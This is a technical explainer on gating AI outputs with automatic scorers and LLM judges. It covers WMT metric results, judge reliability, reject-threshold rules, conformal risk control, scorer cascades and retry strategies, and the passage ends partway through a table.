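The best judges, which used no reference, beat the scorers that had one. That is encouraging for a gate, which never has a reference, but neither column measures how well the judges would reject bad translations. *Hy-MT3* claims that all scorers based on language models clearly outperform conventional ones, but its own table ranks the Llama judge below chrF on both measures. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the official findings in the conference programme under the title "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If that title is right, a service may not need the most expensive judge, although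 none of the rows that Tencent chose to reproduce clearly shows a small open model doing well.

Tencent also tested its own scorer, TransRubric, which uses Gemini 3.6 Flash to mark errors against a rubric. TransRubric scored 0.744 at comparing translations and 0.920 at ranking systems. The plain Gemini entry scored 0.736 and 0.924, so the rubric made little difference.

In another test, Tencent compared TransRubric, this time with two different judge models, against ten professional annotators on 651 translations. The ten annotators' scores for each translation had a standard deviation of about 16 points out of 100, compared with 3 points over ten runs of TransRubric. These figures measure different things, since the first reflects disagreement between people and the second reflects variation between runs of the same program. A better comparison is agreement with a standard that experts made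 by revising the annotators' scores. TransRubric put two translations in the same order as the standard 60% of the time, while the annotators averaged 55%, even though a standard based partly on their own scores should have favoured them.

### What WMT found in 2025

The 2025 results were less favourable to judge models. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs, with the output of about 20 translation systems for each pair. Nine scorers were baselines, 12 were language models that the organisers gave the same simple prompt, and research teams submitted the rest. For 14 of the language pairs, two people rated each translation with ESA, and the main results use the first set of ratings. The other two pairs had MQM ratings.

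The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs that had references:

| Scorer | What it sees | Ranking systems (SPA) | Comparing translations (tie-calibrated accuracy) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | Source and translation | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Source and translation | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, which compares meanings of words | Translation and reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Translation and reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
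| sentinel-cand | Translation only | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | Source and translation | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| sentinel-src | Source only | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 was the best scorer at ranking systems, but it was worse at comparing individual translations than chrF, which only measures character overlap with a reference translation. Lavie and colleagues call this surprising and don't settle on a cause, but they suggest that the difficult source texts, longer segments, smaller number of segments or wider range of languages may have contributed.

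Claude 4's low score may be partly due to too many ties. The baseline sentinel-src never sees the translation, so it gives every translation of a text the same score and is right only when people scored two translations equally. It got 0.193, which suggests that about a fifth of the pairs were ties. Ordering every pair at random would then get about 0.40, because it would be right on half of the other four fifths. Claude 4 got 0.352, which is lower, so it probably gave many pairs the same score when people preferred one of them.

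In 2026, judge models led on both measures. Newer models are probably part of the reason, and the change of measure may be too, since PDP never requires a scorer to call a tie exactly. The references also changed. In 2025 professional translators wrote them from scratch, while in 2026 people edited machine translations or a program selected them. Because of these changes, comparing the two years' results doesn't measure how much the judges improved.

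Sentinel-cand, which sees only the translation, agreed with people better than CometKiwi, which also sees the source. It also did better on the two language pairs without references, scoring 0.593 for ranking systems against CometKiwi's 0.517. Fluency and accuracy must therefore be correlated in the test data, or CometKiwi must be making poor use of the source. The summary service could run the same check by hiding the article from its classifier. If agreement with people hardly drops, the classifier is mostly judging style.

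Lavie and colleagues tried several other ways of looking at the data:

- Replacing SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy changed no scorer's result by more than 0.033. But SPA separated the scorers into 20 statistically distinct groups, compared with 10.
- Scorers that compare words with a reference did about 0.15 worse on language pairs where people thought the reference itself was poor. Several judge models that don't use references did 0.14 to 0.20 better on those pairs. The languages differed too, so reference quality may not be the whole cause.
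- A difference of 1.5 points between two systems on GPT-4.1's scale had an 80% chance of being statistically significant by GPT-4.1's own scores. It took 6.1 points for an 80% chance that human ratings would show a significant difference.

The last result means that a judge comparing two versions of a summariser can be very consistent about a difference that people wouldn't notice.

### Finding the catastrophic translations

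One analysis from 2025 comes close to testing a gate. Some systems had translated into the wrong language, dialect or script, for example by writing Serbian in Latin letters when the task was Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues called a translation catastrophic if its ESA score was below 10, and measured how well each scorer could pick these out. They used F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

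$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

They also treated the second human annotator as if that person were another scorer:

| Translation from English into | Second annotator | Best scorer | Baseline that sees only the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

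The same F1 means very different things in different rows because the share of catastrophic translations, $b$, varies. A scorer that flags everything has a precision of $b$ and a recall of 1, so its F1 is $2b/(1+b)$, or 76% when $b = 0.61$. Many scorers got exactly 76% on Arabic, including the baseline that never saw a translation, so they probably flagged everything. For Serbian, the lowest F1 of any scorer was 7%, which implies that no more than about 4% of translations were catastrophic. GPT-4.1's 74% on Serbian is therefore a strong result, although the second annotator did clearly better.

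In Russian, the second annotator agreed with the first no better than the source-only baseline did, so a scorer had hardly any consistent human judgement to learn. In Icelandic, the best scorer agreed with the first annotator more often than the second annotator did. This doesn't show that the scorer is better than a person, because the first annotator's labels may also be wrong.

The scorers' figures are also somewhat too high, because Lavie and colleagues chose each scorer's threshold to give the best F1 on the same translations they used for the reported results. An operator has to set the threshold before the outputs arrive.

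### When the writer has trained on the scorer

Some teams train their translation systems to get high marks from an automatic scorer. The scorer may then overrate those systems, because they have learned to produce whatever it rewards, including things people don't care about. To check for this, Lavie and colleagues recalculated SPA using only systems that were very unlikely to have been trained this way, mostly general language models and public translation services.

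COMET-22, a common training target, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1 barely changed, from 0.849 to 0.840. Sentinel-cand rose the most, from 0.572 to 0.684, which may mean that the tuned systems had learned to produce text that trained scorers generally rate highly. The remaining systems also differed from the excluded ones in other ways, so tuning may not explain the whole change. CometKiwi rose only from 0.526 to 0.551, so its poor result needs another explanation.

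Lavie and colleagues advise against evaluating a system with any scorer used in its training. The same caution makes sense if the summary service uses its classifier to choose among retries. The chosen summaries will score well on the classifier because the service selected them for their scores, so people or an independent scorer should check whether they are better.

### A correlation that hides poor choices

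The difference between an overall correlation and useful choices can be large. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality labels that came with the data. Landesberg then supposed that a system delivered the answer with the highest score, and measured

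$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's choices} - \text{quality of random choices}}{\text{quality of best possible choices} - \text{quality of random choices}},$$

where each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery was only 21%. In one of Landesberg's examples, the four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice averages 0.74 and the best is 0.90. A recovery of 21% would mean an average quality of about 0.78. The judge found the best answer for 32% of prompts, and a random choice would find it for about 25%.

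The correlation looked good mainly because some prompts got better answers than others. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variation in the quality labels and 74% of the variation in the judge's scores. A judge's scores can match the labels on which prompts got good answers without identifying the best answer to a given prompt. The correlation fell to 0.27 once each prompt's average was removed. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time.

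Differences between prompts matter for a gate. If a model writes bad summaries of one kind of article, a gate should reject most of them, and a scorer that detects only that difference would be of some use. So neither the low recovery nor the correlation of 0.47 shows how well GPT-5 would work as a gate. Landesberg also took the quality labels as given and didn't collect new human ratings, so the results depend on the accuracy of those labels.

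Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than asking it to score each one alone. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, choosing by individual scores recovered 21% of the possible gain, and choosing by direct comparison recovered 61%. Direct comparison also reduced ties from 60% to 4%. In 3,662 pairs, the individual scores had tied although one answer was labelled better. Direct comparison nearly always chose one of the two answers in these pairs, and it was right 79% of the time, more often when the difference in quality was large.

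The 500 easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer inflate the 61%. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four, and Landesberg reports that the gains weren't universal with four answers. The result supports pairwise prompts mainly for choosing between two retries.

### How many labelled failures are enough

Suppose the summary service tests its gate on 200 summaries that people have labelled bad, and the gate rejects 170. Its estimated recall is 85%, but another 200 bad summaries would give a slightly different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. With $\hat{r}$ the observed recall, $n$ the number of bad summaries, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

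$$\frac{\hat{r} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{r}(1-\hat{r})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If the gate catches 170 of 200 bad summaries in a test, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate is about 79% to 89%. At 400 bad summaries a day, it could be missing between 43 and 82 of them.

| Bad summaries tested | Rejected | 95% interval for recall | Random summaries to label |
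| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 34 | 71% to 93% | 1,000 |
| 200 | 170 | 79% to 89% | 5,000 |
| 800 | 680 | 82% to 87% | 20,000 |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many bad summaries. The false rejection rate is much easier to estimate because good summaries are plentiful. The 1,000 random summaries in the first row would include about 960 good ones. If the gate rejected 48 of them, the interval would be 3.8% to 6.6%, or roughly 360 to 630 good summaries rejected a day.

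An overall recall figure can hide a kind of failure that the gate often misses. At WMT25, research teams built sets of deliberately difficult translations, and Lavie and colleagues report that scorers were prone to accept fluent text unrelated to the source. The service should therefore calculate recall for each row of its failure table, though some rows will have few examples. If lost qualifications account for a tenth of the 200 bad summaries, that row has only 20. Even if the gate caught all 20, it could plausibly miss one in seven such failures over time, because a gate with that miss rate would still catch 20 in a row about 5% of the time.

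The formula is valid only if the bad summaries are a random sample and independent of one another. If several summaries come from the same article, they may fail for the same reason, which would make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives. Landesberg handled a similar problem by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers.

It is better to compare two scorers by running both on the same summaries and looking only at those where they differ. Suppose the judge catches 170 of 200 bad summaries and the classifier catches 176, with the classifier catching 14 that the judge misses and the judge catching 8 that the classifier misses. A fair coin tossed 22 times gives a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 about 29% of the time, so this would be weak evidence that the classifier is better. The operator should also compare false rejections, since either scorer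 could catch more bad summaries by rejecting more summaries overall.

### Keeping the test data separate

The service needs three sets of labelled summaries:

1. *Training data*, to fit the classifier or to improve the judge's prompt.
2. *Threshold data*, to turn scores into probabilities and choose the threshold.
3. *Test data*, to estimate recall and precision once everything else is fixed.

If developers choose a prompt or threshold because it did well on some summaries, its result on those summaries is partly luck. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 40 bad summaries, and every prompt has a true recall of 85%. If the prompts' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would catch about 38, an apparent recall of nearly 95%. Real prompts make many of the same mistakes, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but not zero. Testing the chosen prompt on new summaries would give an estimate of about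 85%.

WMT26 made it difficult to choose a threshold to fit the human ratings. A team entering its quality scores in the error-free task had to submit a threshold with them, and the human ratings wouldn't be complete until about September, a month after the deadline. The public leaderboard therefore compared entries only with automatically produced labels.

A company testing its own gate has no such protection, and the easiest mistake is to reuse the test data. If the gate does badly, developers will want to read the bad summaries it missed and fix the prompt. They can, but those summaries then belong with the training data, and the next estimate needs new ones. Because bad summaries are so scarce, it makes sense to experiment mostly on the first two sets and use the test set only when the gate is ready to go live.

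## Setting the threshold for rejection

Even when a scorer's probabilities are accurate, the threshold for rejection should depend on how harmful it is to reject a summary compared with delivering a bad one. Rejecting summaries with at least a 50% chance of being bad makes sense only if a rejection does half as much harm as delivering a bad summary. If a rejection does much less harm than that, the threshold should be much lower.

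### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that an output is bad, $M$ the harm of delivering a bad output, and $F$ the expected cost of the fallback. Delivering the output costs $pM$ on average, because the harm occurs only if the output is bad. Rejecting it costs $F$. Rejection is therefore cheaper when $pM > F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{M}.$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). $M$ and $F$ can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both.

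Suppose a bad summary does 20 units of harm. If the service can replace a rejected summary with the article's opening paragraph, which does 1 unit of harm because readers find it less useful, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If a person reviews each rejected summary instead, and the operator counts each review as equivalent to 5 units of harm, the threshold is 25%. If a summary has a 10% chance of being bad, the service should reject it in the first case and deliver it in the second, so the operator has to choose the fallback before setting the threshold.

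$F$ also has to include the chance that the fallback fails. If a retry adds 0.2 to $F$ for computing and delay, and the new summary is bad 4% of the time, then $F = 0.2 + 0.04 \times 20 = 1$, and the threshold is again 5%. But an article that caused one failure may well cause another. If 20% of retries are bad, $F$ is 4.2 and the threshold rises to 21%.

When some failures do more harm than others, the gate should compare $F$ with the total expected harm. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule in this general form. For example, suppose a wrong figure does 40 units of harm and an added fact does 5. A summary with a 3% chance of a wrong figure and a 10% chance of an added fact has an expected harm of $1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7$. The gate should reject it if the fallback has $F = 1$, but not if it has $F = 5$.

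The rule applies to each summary separately, not to the rejected pile as a whole. Here is one way the service's 10,000 daily summaries might divide when sorted by their probability of being bad (the numbers are invented, but the first two groups together are the 820 summaries that the gate in the running example rejects):

| Summaries, most suspicious first | Bad | Good | Share bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
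| First 336 | 240 | 96 | 71% |
| Next 484 | 100 | 384 | 21% |
| Next 1,480 | 40 | 1,440 | 2.7% |
| Last 7,700 | 20 | 7,680 | 0.26% |

The gate should reject the first two groups at a threshold of 5%, but only the first at 25%. The average for all 820 summaries is 41%, which is above 25% even though they include a group of 484 that isn't worth sending to a reviewer.

### Why the rule needs calibrated probabilities

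A scorer is calibrated if about 5% of the outputs it gives a 5% probability of being bad are in fact bad, and likewise for other probabilities. Without calibration, comparing a score with $F/M$ can lead to badly wrong decisions. For the classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad summaries, after correcting for the base rate, a 5% threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.56 and a 25% threshold to about 0.89. An operator who used a raw score of 0.05 as the 5% threshold would reject summaries with as little as a 0.2% chance of being bad.

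The probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that once a probability is clearly on one side of the threshold, its exact value doesn't change the decision. A gate with a 5% threshold makes the same decision whether a summary's true probability is 60% or 90%.

A model's own confidence is a poor basis for setting the threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested six open models on tasks such as extracting names and answering factual questions. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% to 80%, and the models were most overconfident on the tasks where they made the most errors.

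Purpose-built scorers can do better, but perhaps not well enough for a low threshold. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured the calibration of Jev, a commercial scorer that returns probabilities instead of written verdicts. On two sets of yes-or-no criteria, its probabilities were off by an average of 6 and 10 percentage points. Errors of that size would be tolerable around 50%, but they are larger than a 5% threshold. These averages cover all scores, so the operator has to check the error near 5% separately.

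If the probabilities are unreliable, the operator can choose a threshold directly from a random sample of labelled outputs. For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the misses and rejections in the sample and calculates $M \times \text{misses} + F \times \text{rejections}$. The threshold with the lowest total is the estimated best. This method only requires the scorer to put outputs in a useful order.

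### The curve of error against coverage

As the threshold becomes stricter, coverage falls and, with a good scorer, so does the share of delivered outputs that are bad. Plotting one against the other gives an error-coverage curve, usually called a risk-coverage curve. These are four points on the curve for the summary service, with the daily cost of each when a bad summary costs 20:

| Summaries rejected | Coverage | Bad among delivered | Cost if $F = 1$ | Cost if $F = 5$ |
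| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 4.0% | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 336 | 96.6% | 1.7% | 3,536 | 4,880 |
| 820 | 91.8% | 0.65% | 2,020 | 5,300 |
| 2,300 | 77.0% | 0.26% | 2,700 | 11,900 |

The best number of summaries to reject is 820 with the cheap fallback and 336 with human review. Rejecting 2,300 and having people review them all would be worse than having no gate.

The error rate depends on which outputs the denominator includes. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, distinguish the share of delivered outputs that are bad from the share of all outputs that are both bad and delivered. For the gate in the running example, these are 60 of 9,180 (0.65%) and 60 of 10,000 (0.60%). The two rates differ much more when a gate rejects most outputs.

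Researchers often reduce the first kind of curve to a single number, the area under it. Traub and colleagues show that this gives too much weight to bad outputs that the scorer ranks as safest. A bad output ranked first counts at every level of coverage, including levels so low that it is half or a third of everything delivered. With 10,000 outputs, it adds about 14 times as much to the area as a bad output ranked 5,000th. Their proposed alternative uses the second kind of error rate, and the bad output ranked first then adds twice as much. Switching to this alternative changed the ranking of scoring methods on five of their six datasets.

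An operator choosing a threshold needs to see a particular part of the curve rather than the area under it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies scientific reasoning, reports the error at 80% and 90% coverage as well as the area. For the summary service, the relevant part would be coverage above 90%, since the service is unlikely to reject more than a tenth of its summaries.

### When review capacity is fixed

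Sometimes a team can't quantify how bad a rejection is but knows how many rejected outputs its staff can handle. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this as a problem where the processing rate is the bottleneck. If 10,000 summaries arrive each day and reviewers can check 200, the gate should reject the 200 most likely to be bad. The threshold is then the score that 2% of recent summaries exceed, and finding it takes no labels.

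Franc and colleagues prove that minimising cost, maximising coverage for a given error rate, and minimising error for a given coverage all lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks outputs by expected harm and rejects those above a cut-off. Only the cut-off depends on the goal. Their solution also covers ties, which matter when a judge model uses only a few whole-number scores. If 120 summaries get the worst score and 400 get the next worst, reviewers with room for 200 should take all 120 and a random 80 of the 400.

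The threshold doesn't have to send reviewers as many summaries as they can handle. In the example above, reviewers who could handle 820 summaries a day should do so only if their time would otherwise go to waste, because the second group of 484 contains too few bad summaries to justify 5 units of work each.

### What a clean test proves

A service may want to promise an error rate instead of minimising a cost, for instance that at most 1% of delivered summaries are bad. The first check is whether the promise is feasible. Kotte gives the smallest share of outputs that any gate must reject to bring a base rate $b$ down to a target $\alpha$:

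$$\frac{b - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For the summary service this is $0.03/0.99$, or about 303 summaries a day, and a scorer could meet the target with that few rejections only if it rejected no good summaries. On the hardest set of questions in Kotte's tests, the models were wrong 80% of the time, so meeting a 10% error target would require withholding at least 78% of answers.

The next step is to test the gate. Suppose people check a random sample of 300 summaries that the gate accepted, and all 300 are good. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be

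$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049.$$

If a service checks 300 outputs and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 300 outputs, and a higher rate would make that even less likely. With $n$ outputs and no failures, the 95% upper bound is roughly $3/n$.

A good gate can easily fail this test. The one in the running example has a true failure rate of 0.65%, which meets the target, but a sample of 300 accepted summaries would contain no failures only about 14% of the time. With a sample of 1,000, the service could claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence if at most four summaries were bad. The example gate would pass that test about 22% of the time, because 0.65% is too close to 1% for 1,000 labels to separate them reliably.

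### Testing many thresholds without fooling yourself

The 95% applies to one threshold chosen before the test. Trying many thresholds on the same labelled outputs and keeping whichever passes has the same flaw as picking the best of 20 prompts. If 20 thresholds all had true failure rates just above 1% and were tested independently, at least one would pass up to 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). Testing them on the same outputs would lower that figure, but it could still be well above 5%.

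Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this by treating each threshold as a separate hypothesis. One version of their method works as follows:

1. List the thresholds from strictest to most lenient before looking at the labels.
2. For the strictest, count the accepted outputs and the bad ones among them. Calculate the chance of seeing so few bad outputs if the true rate were 1%.
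3. If that chance is at most 5%, the threshold passes. Move on to the next one.
4. Stop at the first threshold that fails, and use the last one that passed.

Here is what would happen with 2,000 random labelled summaries in the same proportions as before:

| Threshold | Accepted | Bad | Chance of so few at a 1% rate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 1,540 | 4 | 0.06% | Pass |
| Middle | 1,836 | 12 | 8% | Fail |
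| Lenient | 1,933 | 32 | Not calculated | Not tested |

The procedure selects the strict threshold, which rejects 23% of summaries, even though the middle one also meets the target. With 3,000 labels in the same proportions, the middle threshold would pass. At three minutes per label, the extra 1,000 would take 50 hours and let the service deliver about 1,480 more summaries a day.

The procedure can test each threshold at the full 5% level because it stops at the first failure. It can certify a threshold that misses the target only if it certifies the earliest such threshold in the list, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This argument holds only if the order of the list doesn't depend on the labels.

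A simpler version tests the thresholds in any order but divides the 5% among them. With 20 thresholds, each gets 0.25%, so a test without failures would need about 600 accepted outputs instead of 300. In their experiments, testing in a fixed order certified more useful thresholds than dividing the 5% did.

### Conformal risk control

*Learn then Test* limits the chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the target. A later method limits the average error instead, and usually needs fewer labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, consider a setting $\lambda$, where a higher value means a stricter gate. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the loss on labelled output $i$, here 1 if the output is bad and the gate delivers it, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled outputs, average loss $\hat{R}_n(\lambda)$ and largest possible loss $B$, the method picks the most lenient setting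 $\hat{\lambda}$ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \leq \alpha.$$

The guarantee for the next output is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat{\lambda})\big] \leq \alpha.$$

For the summary service, $B = 1$ and the condition becomes $(\text{misses} + 1)/(n + 1) \leq \alpha$. With 1,000 random labelled summaries and a 1% target, the service can choose the most lenient threshold that lets through at most nine bad summaries.

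The extra 1 stands for the next summary, whose label is unknown and which is therefore counted as the worst case. If the average loss over all 1,001 summaries is still at most 1%, and the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, its expected loss is also at most 1%.

The guarantee holds only on average over possible samples of labelled outputs, so the threshold set from a particular sample may let through more than 1%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that an observed error rate can therefore exceed the target without contradicting the guarantee.

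It also covers the share of *all* outputs that are both bad and delivered, not the share of delivered outputs that are bad. A gate that delivered a tenth of its outputs could satisfy a 1% target even if nearly 10% of the delivered outputs were bad. The method requires a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter, but the error rate among delivered outputs can rise. If a gate delivers 100 outputs, two of them bad, and a stricter setting rejects 20 good ones, the rate rises from 2% to 2.5%.

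Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for this second rate, with an added allowance. Let $K$ be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the sorted list when one labelled output is removed. The expected error rate among delivered outputs is then at most

$$\alpha + \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

If $K$ averaged 3 with 1,000 labelled outputs, the allowance would be about 0.6 percentage points. That is small compared with a 25% target, but more than half of a 1% target. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small when the scorer ranks outputs reasonably well.

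One system can use both methods. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for made-up content. It uses *Learn then Test* for omissions because that part has two settings to choose at once.

### When new inputs differ from the test data

Both methods assume that future inputs resemble the labelled ones. Conformal risk control specifically assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled outputs and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. An October 2026 refinement, *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, keeps this assumption and also holds the scorer fixed. If the service starts covering court rulings or switches to a new summarising model, the guarantee no longer applies.

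A small change in the inputs can do only limited damage. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that the share of outputs that are both bad and delivered can rise by no more than the overall difference between the old and new inputs. If 3% of the service's articles become a kind absent from the labelled sample, and the rest stay the same, a guaranteed limit of 1% rises to 4%.

Larger changes can make a threshold unreliable. When Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the base rate of errors was above the target, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each output did no better on these abrupt changes, though it cut violations of the target from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually. It also requires feedback on whether each delivered output was bad, which the summary service usually doesn't get.

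A change in the mix of inputs can make a threshold miss its error target. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested what happens when hard inputs become more common. A single threshold exceeded the target in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds for each group kept the error at or near it. In another comparison from the same paper, setting separate thresholds by subject and difficulty cut the violation rate from 11% with a single threshold to zero, but it also cut the share of inputs answered from 85% to 48%. Grouping by subject alone halved the violation rate and kept the share answered at 83%.

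The summary service could reasonably start with separate thresholds for news and medical papers. Each group needs its own labelled sample, so splitting the data into many small groups would leave too few bad summaries in each to choose a threshold well.

### Sending borderline cases to a second scorer

The summary service could save money by letting its classifier decide most cases and sending only the borderline ones to a judge model, an arrangement called a cascade.

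A cascade is more accurate than the second scorer alone only if the first scorer is right on some of the cases it keeps that the second would get wrong. Suppose the classifier keeps 9,000 of 10,000 summaries. Among those, it is right on 60 that the judge would get wrong, and wrong on 40 that the judge would get right. The cascade then gets 20 more summaries right than the judge would alone, a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

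*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The second stage was one of three low-cost judge models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The researchers compared all of them with human labels on nine panels, including essays, chat replies and chemistry answers.

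The largest gain over the best single scorer was 2.7 points. Even that figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same items they used to measure the gain. In the main runs, when they chose the threshold on half the items and tested it on the other half, cascades that began with Jev were less accurate than the best single scorer on six of the nine panels.

The main reason was that the scorers made the same mistakes. On Jev's 84 most confident errors in the rating-scale panels, the judge models repeated its wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the expected 50% or so if their errors had been independent. A cascade keeps Jev's confident verdicts without passing them to the second scorer, which would rarely have corrected these errors anyway.

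Cascades that began with the Decider had less to gain from a second stage, because a version of the Decider was already the best single scorer on six panels. With more expensive judges as the second stage, no cascade beat the best single scorer from either price range by more than 1.7 points. The researchers didn't try the vendors' most powerful models.

On seven of the nine panels, a cascade starting with Jev matched the best low-cost judge at less than half the cost. On a panel of medical chat replies, it cost about 16% as much.

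These results measure accuracy over all items, not how many rare failures are caught. In the summary service, one percentage point of accuracy is 100 summaries a day, equal to a quarter of the bad ones. A small gain could be valuable if it came from catching more bad summaries. The operator can check this by running the second scorer on labelled bad summaries that the first passes and counting how many it catches.

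The service should also treat cases near its own threshold as borderline. The study sought a second opinion on the items with the lowest confidence, which for a yes-or-no question are those with probabilities near 50%. With a 25% threshold, the cases worth a second opinion are those near 25%, such as the group of 484 summaries, 100 of which were bad.

Delivering that whole group does 2,000 units of harm a day. Suppose a second scorer catches 50 of the 100 bad summaries and wrongly rejects 38 of the 384 good ones, and each human review of a rejected summary counts as 5 units. The total falls to $50 \times 20 + 88 \times 5 = 1{,}440$. If the second scorer shares the first one's blind spots and catches only 20 bad summaries, with the same false rejections, the total is 1,890, and the 484 extra checks are worth running only if together they count for less than 110 units.

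## Replacing a rejected output: retrying, revising and switching models

When a summary is rejected, the service can try to get a better one instead of using the article's opening paragraph or turning to a reviewer. It can ask the same model for a new summary, have the model correct the old one, delete the claims that the article doesn't support, or send the article to a different model. The right choice depends mostly on why the first summary was bad.

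### Retrying

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a bad summary once and a good one the next time. The *temperature* $T$ controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, it picks that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose only two tokens are possible, with raw scores of 2 and 1. The model picks the first one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, and 99% of the time at 0.2. At 0 it always picks the token with the highest score, so a retry would normally give the same text.

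Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, has a well-known retry rule. It transcribes long recordings in 30-second segments and sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes how the system tries to escape:

1. Transcribe the segment at temperature 0.
2. Calculate the average log probability of the tokens, and compress the text with gzip, a standard file compression program.
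3. If the average is below −1, or the compression ratio is above 2.4, raise the temperature by 0.2 and transcribe again.
4. Stop when the text passes both tests or the temperature has reached 1.0, which allows six attempts in all.

Neither test needs a reference answer. The log probability test catches improbable text, since an average of −1 corresponds to a probability of about 0.37 per token. The gzip test catches loops, because gzip stores a repeated passage only once and so shrinks repetitive text a lot.

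There is little evidence that the rule helps. In the 2022 paper's comparison on seven sets of recordings, adding the retry rule to beam search, which keeps several candidate transcripts at once, changed none of the reported error rates, although the paper calls both techniques crucial for long recordings. Beam search may already have removed most of the loops, or the remaining ones may have been too rare to affect an average. The signals that trigger a retry are also poor at detecting made-up transcripts. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports an F1 of only 23.6% for a classifier trained to detect them from Whisper's average log probability, compression ratio and estimated probability of silence.

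The rule is still in use. *CAST* (2026) describes a deployed television captioning system that checks each segment for a phrase repeated at least six times in a row. When it finds one, it transcribes the segment again at temperatures from 0 to 1. If the repetition remains, the system splits the segment near the point where the repetition seems to begin and transcribes the two parts separately. If no split works, it keeps the original transcript, so a failed repair never deletes words. The detector flagged 55 of 9,001 segments in one run.

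Some installations lack the rule, though. vLLM, a program for running models, has no settings for Whisper's thresholds, so operators have to write the retry step themselves, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). Some versions of Whisper still need that step. On test clips with a known number of repeated sounds, the worst 5% of transcripts from the "turbo" version contained more than 18 times as many repeats as the audio.

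Retrying works best when the first failure happened by chance. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) slightly altered source sentences to provoke severe translation errors, and found that further sampling fixed the vast majority of ChatGPT's errors. Other failures recur on almost every attempt, and retrying those is risky.

### Why repeated retries let errors through

Suppose the summary service receives a hard article, on which 80% of the model's attempts are bad. The gate still catches 85% of bad summaries and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Each attempt then has three possible results:

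- The summary is bad and passes, with probability $0.80 \times 0.15 = 0.12$.
- The summary is good and passes, with probability $0.20 \times 0.95 = 0.19$.
- The gate rejects the summary, with probability 0.69.

If the service retries until a summary passes, the chance that it delivers a bad one is

$$\frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.19} \approx 39\%.$$

Extra attempts don't lower this figure. They only make it more likely that the service delivers something.

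Hard articles also make up a growing share of those that need another attempt. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 articles are hard in this way and the model never fails on the other 9,500, which gives the usual 400 bad summaries:

| Attempt | Summaries scored | Passed | Bad among those passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10,000 | 9,180 | 60 (0.65%) |
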